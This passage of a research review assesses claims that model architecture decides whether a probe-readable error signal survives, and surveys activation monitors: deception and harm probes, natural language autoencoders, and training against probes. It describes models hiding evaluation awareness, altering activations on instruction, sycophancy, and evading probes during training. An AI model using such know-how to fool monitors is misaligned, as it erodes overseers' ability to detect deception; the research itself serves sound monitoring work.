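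Outside Pythia, models split less clearly into two groups. Google's Gemma 3 4B scores 0.191, between the collapsed and healthy ranges. Qwen 2.5 14B averages 0.214, but four of its seven probes scored about 0.185 and the other three about 0.251. By Carmichael's thresholds, a lab that trained only one probe could classify this model as either healthy or indeterminate.

The collapsed models may not all have lost the signal in the same way or for the same reason. Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B both end up with a correlation near 0.10 after the controls. In Pythia, the probe hardly tracks the loss even before the controls. For Llama, Carmichael reports that the controls remove 75.8% of the raw correlation, which implies a raw value near 0.38. The Llama probe therefore tracks the loss fairly well, but mostly by detecting low confidence.

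### Whether depth and head count are the cause

In the Pythia suite, the models with 24 layers are also the only ones with 16 heads, so the collapse could come from the depth, the number of heads, the combination, or some other feature these models share. Carmichael acknowledges that the data cannot separate these possibilities.

The scores also follow no simple trend that a designer could use. Models with 16 and 32 layers are healthy, so the problem appears at 24 layers but doesn't persist as depth increases. Head count shows no consistent trend either, because models with 12 and 32 heads are healthy. The same is true of the ratio of layers to heads, which is 1.5 in the collapsed models, 2 in the healthy 1B model, and between 0.75 and 1 in the rest. One narrow combination of layers and heads could still cause the collapse, but without a mechanism to explain it, there is little reason to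 expect the same effect in a new model.

Carmichael found only a hint of a mechanism. In the experiment, Carmichael replaced the output of an early feedforward network with its average value and measured how the probe's score changed. The score rose in Llama 3.2 1B and fell in Llama 3.2 3B. The intervention damaged the models' predictions so badly that Carmichael relies only on the direction of the change, and the result does not explain why depth or heads should matter.

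Comparing models of the same shape from different families is more revealing. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024, but Carmichael scores them at 0.290 and 0.105. Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B share another shape and score 0.240, 0.313 and 0.093. The same shape can therefore be healthy in one family and collapse in another, as it does in Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B.

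These families differ in architectural details as well as in data and training, so the comparisons don't prove that the training recipe is responsible. But they do show that depth, width and head count are not enough to predict the score. Carmichael accepts this, writing that "no tested configuration collapses universally across recipes". The causal claim is that configuration decides the outcome once a lab has fixed its recipe. This is much less useful to a lab than a general rule, because the lab couldn't use results from Pythia to decide which configurations to avoid. It would have to find out which ones collapse under its own recipe, and perhaps repeat the work whenever the recipe changed.

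Even within Pythia, the training recipe is not completely fixed. Carmichael notes that the learning rate and batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) vary with model size. But *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the suite, reports that the final versions all use batches of 2 million tokens, which leaves the learning rate as the main known difference. EleutherAI changed the learning rate along with model size, as developers usually do, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the model's shape.

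### How strong the statistical evidence is

Carmichael used a permutation test to check how easily the Pythia pattern could arise by chance. Without the deduplicated model, the suite has eight models of different sizes, which form 28 possible pairs. The test compares each pair's average score with the average of the other six models. The two models with 24 layers and 16 heads have the largest gap, 0.163, which gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. This is the lowest p-value the test can produce when it compares two models with the other six.

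The calculation is correct if someone named this pair before seeing the scores, but the paper reports no such prediction. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B also match each other in depth and head count, with 32 layers and 32 heads each. If those two had scored lowest, a reader could have used the same test to implicate their shape instead. Two of the 28 pairs could have produced this kind of finding, so a fairer probability is 2/28, or about 0.07. Adding the deduplicated model lowers the reported p-value to 1/84, or 0.012. That calculation treats the deduplicated model as an independent case, although it has the same shape as the standard 1.4B model and was trained on nearly the same text.

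Models that lose the signal seem to score near 0.10 whatever their configuration, so the close agreement between the collapsed models shows only that they have all lost it, not that configuration is the cause. Pythia 410M and the two 1.4B models score within 0.006 of one another despite large differences in size and width, but Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have different configurations, also score close to 0.10, at 0.091 and 0.093.

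In Carmichael's statistical model across families, the number of weights has no detectable effect (p = 0.951) and family is the strongest predictor. "Family" combines the data, tokeniser, training method and architectural details, so the result is at least as consistent with an effect of the recipe as with an effect of shape.

### Differences between training runs

The small errors in Carmichael's results, often below 0.01, cover only differences between probes. They don't include the variation from retraining the model with different random starting weights or with the same documents in a different order. Apart from the two 1.4B models, each Pythia configuration in the main table has a single training run.

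How much this matters depends on how much scores vary between runs, and nobody seems to have measured that for observability. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons of architectures at around 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. Pythia 1.4B is almost the same size, although it trained on three times as much text. The warning is about architecture comparisons in general, so it does not show that observability is especially noisy.

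Van der Wal and colleagues trained models that allow a direct test. For each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they trained nine new versions with different starting weights and a different arrangement of the data, making ten runs per size with the original. The set includes the collapsed 410M model and two healthy ones, 70M and 160M.

Most measurements were stable across runs, including accuracy on standard tests and the results of probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech and named entities. Two of the fifty runs, both of 410M models, were outliers with sudden jumps in training loss and lower final accuracy. Neither was the original run that Carmichael measured, so this kind of failure does not explain that run's low score. But even without the outliers, the timing of transitions between training phases varied more across runs at 410M than at the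 other four sizes.

The runs agreed less on individual questions than on overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of different runs with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. κ settled at about 0.5, so models with nearly the same accuracy often got different questions wrong. Carmichael's probe is meant to detect such errors. Its direction also accounts for little of the variation in the activations, at least in GPT-2, so it may not be as stable as the linguistic probes.

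All ten versions of Pythia 410M are public, and Carmichael's code runs the full protocol on any model from the Hugging Face repository with one command. If all ten collapsed and the 160M versions did not, random variation would no longer plausibly explain the 410M result. If only some collapsed, the single runs in the main table would be weak evidence about the effect of shape. No independent group appears to have published this test, or any other replication or critique of Carmichael's findings.

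### Attention design and circuits

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about architecture but considers a different kind of readability. The paper, which the ICML machine-learning conference lists for 2026, examines circuits, the groups of components inside a model that carry out a particular task. Researchers can locate a circuit by switching off attention heads and seeing which ones the task depends on. When a task depends on few heads, its circuit should be easier to study and perhaps to monitor.

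The study compared three Pythia models with three Qwen 2.5 models. Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own key and value matrices, whereas Qwen uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Developers adopted grouped-query attention because it reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

Venkatesh used three tasks. The first was to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". The second was to continue a random sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the latest token and copying what came next. The third was to recall simple facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be switched off to cause 80% of the possible damage.

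| Task | Pythia (multi-head) | Qwen 2.5 (grouped-query) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 22 and 28 in the two larger models | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family knew | 50 to 135 | 1 |

Pythia's circuits also varied more with the facts tested. Pythia 6.9B needed 93 ablations on the easier set of facts, which all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on the larger, harder set of facts that it knew. The most important Qwen heads were the same for both sets. Venkatesh argues that a monitor built on a grouped-query circuit would therefore behave more consistently.

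The ablation counts overstate the difference. Qwen's heads share keys and values, so switching off one shared set affects six or seven heads. On the copying task, Qwen 2.5 1.5B needed six ablations, which could affect up to 36 heads, while Pythia 1.4B needed 22. On the naming task, Qwen needed one ablation, which affects six heads, while Pythia needed two. Counted by heads affected, Qwen's advantage at this size disappears on both tasks but remains on factual recall, with six heads for Qwen and 50 for Pythia.

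Even that result may not reflect a compact circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both the naming task and factual recall are in the first layer. Switching off heads there could disrupt almost everything the model does afterwards. As a control, Venkatesh switched off heads in other layers and found no such damage. A stronger control would have tested whether the same first-layer heads also matter for unrelated tasks.

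As in Carmichael's study, it is unclear whether configuration caused the difference. Venkatesh says that the two families differ in data, tokeniser and training recipe as well as in attention, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The prompts also differed, since the Qwen models answered questions and the Pythia models completed sentences.

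A model can also have one kind of readability without the other. Pythia 160M has the most scattered factual circuit in the study, at 135 ablations, but the highest observability score of the nine Pythia models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both use grouped-query attention, but only Mistral keeps Carmichael's signal. Even if both studies are right that architecture matters, a lab would need to decide which kind of readability it wants before choosing a design.

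### The experiment that would settle it

Some of the work needs no new training. Besides the ten versions of Pythia 410M, researchers could score an earlier release of the suite, which includes both collapsed sizes trained with slightly different settings. *Pythia* reports that the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models in that release were trained with batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million. Carmichael writes that the causal claim would be weaker if a model with 24 layers and 16 heads stayed healthy under modified training settings, and scoring these older models would test whether one does.

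Finding the cause would require training models that differ in one respect at a time. Head count is the easiest to isolate, because changing it at a fixed width leaves the number of weights the same. A team could train versions with 8, 16 and 32 heads, all with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. If only the 16-head version collapsed, the number of heads would matter at this depth. If all three collapsed, depth would be the most likely cause.

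The team could then keep 16 heads and vary the depth through 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 layers to see whether observability drops suddenly at 24 layers or changes gradually. Carmichael says a gradual change would also weaken the claim. Deeper models have more weights and would probably predict better, so each model should reach the same loss at the end of a complete learning-rate schedule. The team should also average the scores from several checkpoints near the end, because the 1.4B model's score moved so much late in training.

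Each configuration would need several runs with different random seeds. If shape has no effect and each of two shapes gets three runs, the chance that all three runs of a given shape score below all three of the other is 1 in 20. With five runs each, it is 1 in 252. The team should fix the thresholds, the number of probe training tokens and the predicted outcome before looking at any scores.

A lab choosing its next model would also want the experiment repeated under a second recipe, with different data or a different learning rate. If the same shapes collapsed under both recipes, the lab could rule them out before training. If each recipe had its own bad shapes, the lab would have to run small trials with the recipe it planned to use, and would need evidence that the results hold at full size. If the outcome varied from seed to seed, configuration would be a poor basis for the choice, and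 the lab could only measure its finished models and pick the most readable one.

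## Whether the measured signal matters for safety

Even if configuration decides whether a model keeps the signal, losing it may not matter for safety. Carmichael's probe predicts whether a model did worse on the next token of a Wikipedia article than its confidence implied. Safety monitors look for deception, misuse or sabotage, all of which can occur while a model is predicting text very well. When a model tells a fluent lie, it typically assigns the words a high probability, and there is no original text to compare them with, so the lie doesn't count as a prediction error.

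The signal could still matter for two reasons. Confident mistakes are dangerous in themselves when a model gives medical advice or edits software, so a probe that detected them would be useful. And a model that has lost this signal may also have lost signs of deception or misuse.

### How many errors the probe catches

Carmichael measured the probe's practical value by having two monitors flag the same share of tokens. One flagged the tokens on which the model was least confident, and the other flagged those with the highest probe scores. Carmichael counted any token with above-median loss as an error, so half of all tokens were errors. The table gives the exclusive catch, which is the share of all errors that the probe flagged and the confidence monitor missed.

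| Model | 5% of tokens flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (healthy) | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, smallest (healthy) | 6.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (healthy) | 6.3% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (healthy) | 6.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (collapsed) | 5.9% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (collapsed) | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| Random ranker on GPT-2 | | 8.1% | 13.0% |

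At a 10% flag rate, the probe catches 9.8% of errors on Qwen 2.5 7B and 9.7% on the collapsed Llama 3.1 8B, although Qwen's observability score is nearly three times as high. A lab that chose Qwen's design for this monitor would have raised the share of errors caught by 0.1 percentage points.

Even a monitor that flags tokens at random catches errors that confidence misses, simply because it flags different tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, of which 500 are errors. Carmichael's random baseline for GPT-2 implies that about 95 of the 100 tokens flagged by the confidence monitor are errors, or 19% of all errors. A random monitor also flags 100 tokens, about 50 of them errors. The confidence monitor has already caught 19% of those 50, which leaves about 40, or 8.1% of all errors. In general:

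random exclusive catch = flag rate × (1 − share of errors that confidence catches)

GPT-2's probe beats the random ranker by 2.7 percentage points at a 10% flag rate and by 1.9 points at 20%. A perfect probe could have caught 20% of errors at the 10% rate, so even in a healthy model, the probe misses most of the possible benefit.

Carmichael calculated the random baseline only for GPT-2, but the formula limits its range for the other models. At a 10% flag rate, a confidence monitor that does at least as well as chance catches between 10% and 20% of errors, so a random ranker's exclusive catch must be between 8% and 9%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are therefore between 0.7 and 1.8 points above random. At a 20% flag rate, the baseline is between 12% and 16%, and the two Llama models are at or below the bottom of that range. A probe can do worse than random on this measure if it mostly flags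 the same tokens as the confidence monitor.

The exclusive catch is harsh in one respect, because it ignores false alarms. About half of the random ranker's flags fall on tokens that are not errors, and a probe that found as many new errors with fewer false alarms would be the better monitor. But a lab that could handle more flags could also use confidence alone to flag more tokens. Judging from the two random baselines on GPT-2, confidence catches 19% of errors at a 10% flag rate and 35% at 20%, a gain of 16 points. Adding the probe at a 10% flag rate gains 10.8 points, though it adds fewer flags because the probe and confidence flag some of the same tokens.

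### Question answering and fluent falsehoods

Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to answers from the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test; MedQA, which uses US medical licensing questions; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each answer's score was the average over its tokens. At a 20% flag rate, the probe alone caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of wrong answers in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. The other two were Phi-3 Mini on SQuAD (6.6%) and on MedQA (4.1%).

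A probe trained on Wikipedia text flags some wrong medical answers that confidence misses, but Carmichael did not calculate random baselines for these tests. Flagging 20% of answers at random would catch one in five of the errors that confidence misses. That is 16% of all errors if confidence does no better than chance, and less if it does better. The highest result, 13.4% for Qwen on MedQA, beats random only if confidence caught more than a third of the wrong answers. Carmichael's abstract says the probe catches about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses, but the percentages are shares of all errors. All three models are healthy, so the experiment doesn't show what a lab would lose by using a collapsed one.

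Carmichael tested the probe separately on TruthfulQA answers that were fluent, confident and false. Its AUROC was 0.499 for Qwen, 0.568 for Mistral and 0.556 for Phi-3 Mini, where 0.5 is chance. Carmichael acknowledges that the method detects failures to predict tokens and misses falsehoods that a model has learned to reproduce. This is a serious limit for a safety team because deceptive answers are also likely to be fluent and confident, so a good score gives little reason to expect that this probe would detect deception.

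### Other probes on collapsed models

Collapse could still be a warning sign if models that lose this signal also lose others. Probes trained for other purposes can help test this, since many researchers use Llama models. The best-known example is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B. Carmichael cites their AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Kramár and colleagues count the study as evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent, but Carmichael notes that the probe sometimes responds to deception as a topic when the model doesn't intend to deceive. The result also doesn't show that deception probes work after a collapse, because Carmichael never measured whether the 70B model had collapsed. Its family includes two collapsed models and the healthy Llama 3.2 1B.

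Studies of Llama 3.1 8B are more direct evidence, because Carmichael measured its base version and scored it as collapsed. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether the chat version would give an unsafe response, using only the activations at the end of the prompt. Other AI models labeled the responses as safe or unsafe. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 on requests it had not seen in training.

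The probe for unsafe responses did more than recognise harmful requests. In one example, Llama refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A separate probe for harmful requests scored the prompt at 0.998, while the response probe scored it at 0.069, so the activations reflected both the harmful request and the coming refusal. Among harmful requests alone, the response probe's AUROC was still 0.973. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also reports success with Llama 3.1 8B, where its harmful-content probes reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks.

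Two more studies compared probes with signals from the output. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They used Claude with web search to label each one, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports results for probes that predict wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B, the other collapsed Llama. The table gives AUROCs from both studies. "Token probabilities" means each study's best measure of that kind, and "semantic entropy" measures how much the model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

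| Model and test | Probe | Token probabilities | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, short trivia answers | 0.813 | 0.664 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, biomedical questions | 0.669 | 0.656 | 0.737 |
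| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 0.642 | 0.690 | 0.688 |

In long answers, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B clearly beats both alternatives. This is close to the use Carmichael has in mind, because the probe reads single tokens and finds errors that are hard to detect from the output. On the other tests the advantage shrinks or disappears, and semantic entropy beats the probe on every test of Llama 3.2 3B. However, semantic entropy requires several extra answers to each question, so a probe could still be worth using because it takes little compute.

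These results rule out the claim that collapse makes a model's activations useless to monitors. They do not show that the Llama models lost nothing, since nobody has a version of Llama 3.1 8B that kept Carmichael's signal for comparison. Most of the studies also used chat versions, and chat training might have restored signals that the base models lacked. A high AUROC also does not show how much a probe adds to other monitors. In an earlier experiment on detecting unsafe responses, Li, Yang and colleagues found that the best AI judge that read the response scored 0.01 higher than their probes.

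### Safety probes across families and sizes

If collapse spread to other signals, safety probes should do worse on collapsed models than on healthy ones. Li, Yang and colleagues tested probes for unsafe responses on four model families, and the highest score was on Llama 3.1 8B, a collapsed model. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.938, Mistral 7B 0.899 and Qwen3 8B 0.889. Only Mistral 7B, which has the same shape as Llama 3.1 8B, is known to have a healthy observability score, because Carmichael did not measure the other two. The models also gave different responses, some sets of which may be easier to classify, so Llama's lead doesn't prove that its activations are more readable. Still, the results show no sign of the disadvantage that a general collapse should cause.

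Obeso and colleagues repeated their experiment on long answers with Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. They used a stronger type of probe, which also adds small trainable adjustments to the model, and obtained AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90. The same type of probe scored 0.894 on Llama 3.1 8B. Here too, the collapsed model performs about as well as the others.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studies a different signal, which indicates whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Linear probes detected this signal more easily in larger models. Across the four families tested, size mattered more than family, the reverse of Carmichael's result. A lab could therefore rank designs differently depending on which signal it measured.

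Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made the broadest comparison, covering 15 chat models from four developers, including the collapsed Llama 3.2 3B. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, they trained harm probes and ordinary text classifiers on the same prompts, and tested both on requests reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent or harmless ones looked alarming. Linear probes applied at the end of the user's request had a median AUROC of 0.809, against 0.794 for a comparable classifier that saw only the text. The difference disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

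The probes did have a clear advantage on harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. On these requests, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the text classifier's, and its lead exceeded the margin of error in all 15 models. The collapsed Llama 3.2 3B thus kept some information about harm that a text classifier missed, although the probe needed 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless example prompts to extract it.

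Mishra and colleagues also read the activations just before the reply. A simple monitor of those activations caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. On prompts that one model refused and another answered, the monitor's scores mostly followed each model's own decision. Part of the monitor's lead also came from refusals whose wording the automatic check did not recognise. A monitor like this is therefore a poor safeguard against a model that is fully willing to help with an attack.

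High scores can also come from superficial cues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that harmful-request probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 learned surface patterns and did poorly on unfamiliar data. The models classified requests accurately when asked directly, so the weakness was in the probes. Switching among these three model families would not have solved the problem, because it affected all of them.

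### Which signals training is likely to keep

Harm signals may survive in models where Carmichael's signal does not, because a chat model that refuses harmful requests has to distinguish them from harmless ones, so training favours keeping that information. But if later layers used Carmichael's signal to lower the model's confidence in a wrong token, the model's predictions would improve and the probe's score after the controls would fall. Some collapses could therefore mean that a model makes better use of what it has computed. This would fit Pythia 1.4B, where the signal collapsed, since it predicts text better than the 1B model, where the signal did not, but nobody has shown that this happened.

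The best reply in Carmichael's defence is that safety teams most need signals that a model's behaviour does not reveal. A monitor can easily read that a refusal is coming because the model needs that information to produce its response, but detecting it gains the monitor little. A model pursuing a hidden aim would also have to compute what to do, but training would not necessarily keep a simple, readable record of the aim. That information could be as easy to lose as Carmichael's signal, and tests based on refusals would not reveal the loss.

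The results for persuasive requests and invented facts weaken this reply, because collapsed models kept useful information about both that the simpler alternatives missed. Neither is a hidden aim, though, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception results come from a model without an observability score. A direct test would be to give Pythia 1B and 1.4B the same chat training, teach both to deceive in the same controlled situations, and compare how much deception probes add to what a monitor could learn from the text and output probabilities. If the probes added much less on the 1.4B model, that would be evidence that the two signals disappear together. Until someone finds such a link, a lab worried about deception has more reason to test deception probes on its candidate models than to measure their observability.

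A readable signal can also mislead, because some models can alter their activations when instructed to (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Whether monitors need the original computations

Carmichael's argument also assumes that a monitor benefits from the activations of the model it oversees. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* They asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced a behaviour, or does as well with activations from the same model processing a similar transcript afterwards.

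One of their tasks concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model read an online post about a personal conflict and, after a hint about which answer the user preferred, decided whether the post's author was in the wrong. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In the other task, the model decided whether to accept a proposed code change, and the material contained a planted instruction to accept it. The model answered with a single token, so the monitor had no chain of thought to read.

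The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the model had answered, which left the original activations unchanged. Oldfield and colleagues trained one version on the original run and three others on altered runs, in which they paraphrased the input, put the whole conversation into a single message, or added an instruction at the start of the original conversation. Each version had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The table shows AUROCs for the sycophancy task. The last row is a simple comparison that uses only the probabilities of the two possible answers.

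| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased input | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The monitor with the original run scored highest on average on both tasks for every model tested, but it beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. The answer probabilities alone scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower than the monitor with the original run. For this kind of behaviour, a lab that could not read the original activations would lose little monitoring performance on average.

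However, the altered runs still used the same model's activations. If training had removed a signal from that model, running it again on the same text would probably not bring the signal back. Oldfield and colleagues therefore show that a monitor can often work without the original run, but not that it can work without a readable model. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor for invented facts often doesn't need to read the model that wrote the text. When their stronger probes ran on one model and checked text written by another, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. This works because anyone with the right knowledge can judge whether a citation exists, whichever model wrote it. But the text may contain no trace of a model's reason for giving an answer.

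Access to the original run helped monitors more when the model's behaviour was sensitive to wording. Oldfield and colleagues separated out the cases in which paraphrasing the input changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these cases, and the AUROC of the answer probabilities was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. Monitors with the original run did best on all four models, often by a comparatively large margin. Such cases barely affect an average, but a second reading of a similar text is least likely to reveal what the model did the first time in these cases. The strongest argument for readable activations therefore depends on how often dangerous behaviour is this sensitive to wording. Tests with two possible answers and no written reasoning cannot establish that.

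## Whether better monitors or later training could do the job instead

A lab has little reason to change its next model's architecture if it can recover a lost signal with a better probe or restore it with a short round of extra training. Carmichael's fourth premise is that no such remedy is available.

### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe detects only what lies along a single direction in the activations. If training had changed the error signal into a more complicated pattern, a small neural network might still find it. Carmichael tested this on three collapsed models, using networks with 64 or 128 hidden units. For each model, Carmichael tried twelve combinations of network size, learning rate and training length, chose the one that performed best on one set of Wikipedia articles, and scored it on another set.

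| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M (collapsed) | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.014 |
| Pythia 1.4B (collapsed) | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, first layer (collapsed) | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, last layer (collapsed) | 0.104 | 0.147 | 0.043 |
| GPT-2, smallest (healthy) | 0.293 | 0.339 | 0.046 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (healthy) | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.051 |
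| Qwen 2.5 14B (healthy) | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.067 |

No collapsed model reached the healthy threshold of 0.21, and the healthy models in the table gained slightly more, so the gap between the groups did not close. Pythia 1.4B rose above the detection floor of 0.15, so it would count as indeterminate under the thresholds Carmichael set with linear probes. The test did not include Llama 3.1 8B.

These networks still read one token at one layer. A stronger probe could combine several layers or follow the signal across tokens. Kramár and colleagues improved their cyberattack probe in a similar way, by changing how it pooled scores over a long prompt. Nobody appears to have tried either approach on Carmichael's target.

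A monitor with unlimited compute could always do better, because the activations at all positions together determine the text that the model has read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) concludes that someone who knew the model's weights could compute from that text anything the activations reveal. A collapse therefore makes the information take more compute to extract, and a probe large enough to redo the computation would need as much compute as the second model that probes are meant to replace.

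### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder is a much larger reader, which describes an activation vector in English. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector *h* in place of one token in its prompt and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor sees only that explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

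error = average of ‖*h* − reconstruction of *h*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a closer reconstruction. An explanation doesn't have to be in readable English to earn a high reward, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Their autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

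The explanations have been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations for more than 5% of transcripts also indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote down any such suspicion, so monitoring its written reasoning would not have revealed it.

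But the explanations also invent details, and Denamganaï shows that accurate reconstruction does not make them trustworthy. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "refuses" whenever the activation meant "complies", and the reconstructor had learned the same reversal. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a person reading the explanation would believe the opposite of the truth.

Denamganaï then tested how much a reader can learn from released autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. In one experiment, a language model read the explanation of an activation and had to pick the true description of a conversation from a line-up that included up to eight false ones. Each false description changed one or two claims. Because some line-ups give away the answer by their wording, Denamganaï also ran the test with explanations from the wrong conversation and used that score as a floor:

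gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score for Qwen was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain for Gemma was 26%. The same judge gained almost 100% when it read the conversation itself. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing which claims about that conversation were true.

The other experiment is closer to what a safety team needs, because the conversation does not reveal what the monitor is looking for. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, after a hint such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer partly distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it had not, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and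 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the explanations mentioned a hint, and monitors that read them gained at most 8%. The experiment took explanations at only one position, and those from another might have done better.

In this test a linear probe found information that the autoencoder left out, so the autoencoder is an unpromising way to find a signal that linear probes miss. It may leave out such information because its training rewards explanations more for describing large features of the vector. At least in GPT-2, Carmichael's signal accounts for very little of the variation, so a verbaliser that mentioned it would barely improve the reconstruction.

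No published test seems to have used a model that Carmichael scored as collapsed. Carmichael scored Qwen 2.5 7B as healthy and did not measure Gemma 3 12B or any Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, so a researcher could build and compare autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same shape but very different scores. Even a good result would help audits more than routine monitoring, because an explanation can run to several hundred tokens. Explaining 50 activations from one response could mean generating more than 10,000 tokens.

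### Training a model to keep the signal

If better readers cannot find the signal, a lab could try to train the model so that the signal stays readable. Carmichael calls this "signal engineering" and defines it as designing training procedures that preserve or strengthen chosen signals in the finished model's activations. The case for it rests on Pythia 1.4B, whose early checkpoints scored well before the scores collapsed. Carmichael sees an "intervention window" before that collapse but does not test any intervention. The early signal may also partly reflect word frequency, so it is uncertain whether there was a useful signal to protect.

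The simplest version would train a probe alongside the model and add the probe's error to the model's own loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × probe loss

A larger λ would give more weight to readability. For many targets, prediction and readability need not conflict, but they can with Carmichael's target, because a model that uses the signal to correct its own confidence predicts better and scores lower on readability. A lab that rewarded this score could therefore reward a model for leaving useful information out of its predictions. It would be safer to reward readable signs of deception or misuse, because better prediction does not reduce those signals in the same way.

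### Training against probes

Labs can also train against a probe by penalising the model whenever the probe detects something undesirable. This can make the model behave better, but it can also change the model's activations so that the bad behaviour continues and the probe no longer detects it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

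A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen tested the worry in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B, in a version without built-in safeguards, and a copy of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3 14B. The probes provided the only signal about what the models should change. At each step the model wrote answers to 16 prompts, the probes scored every token of those answers, and the training adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce

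loss = average of max(0, 1 + *s*) + β × drift from the original model

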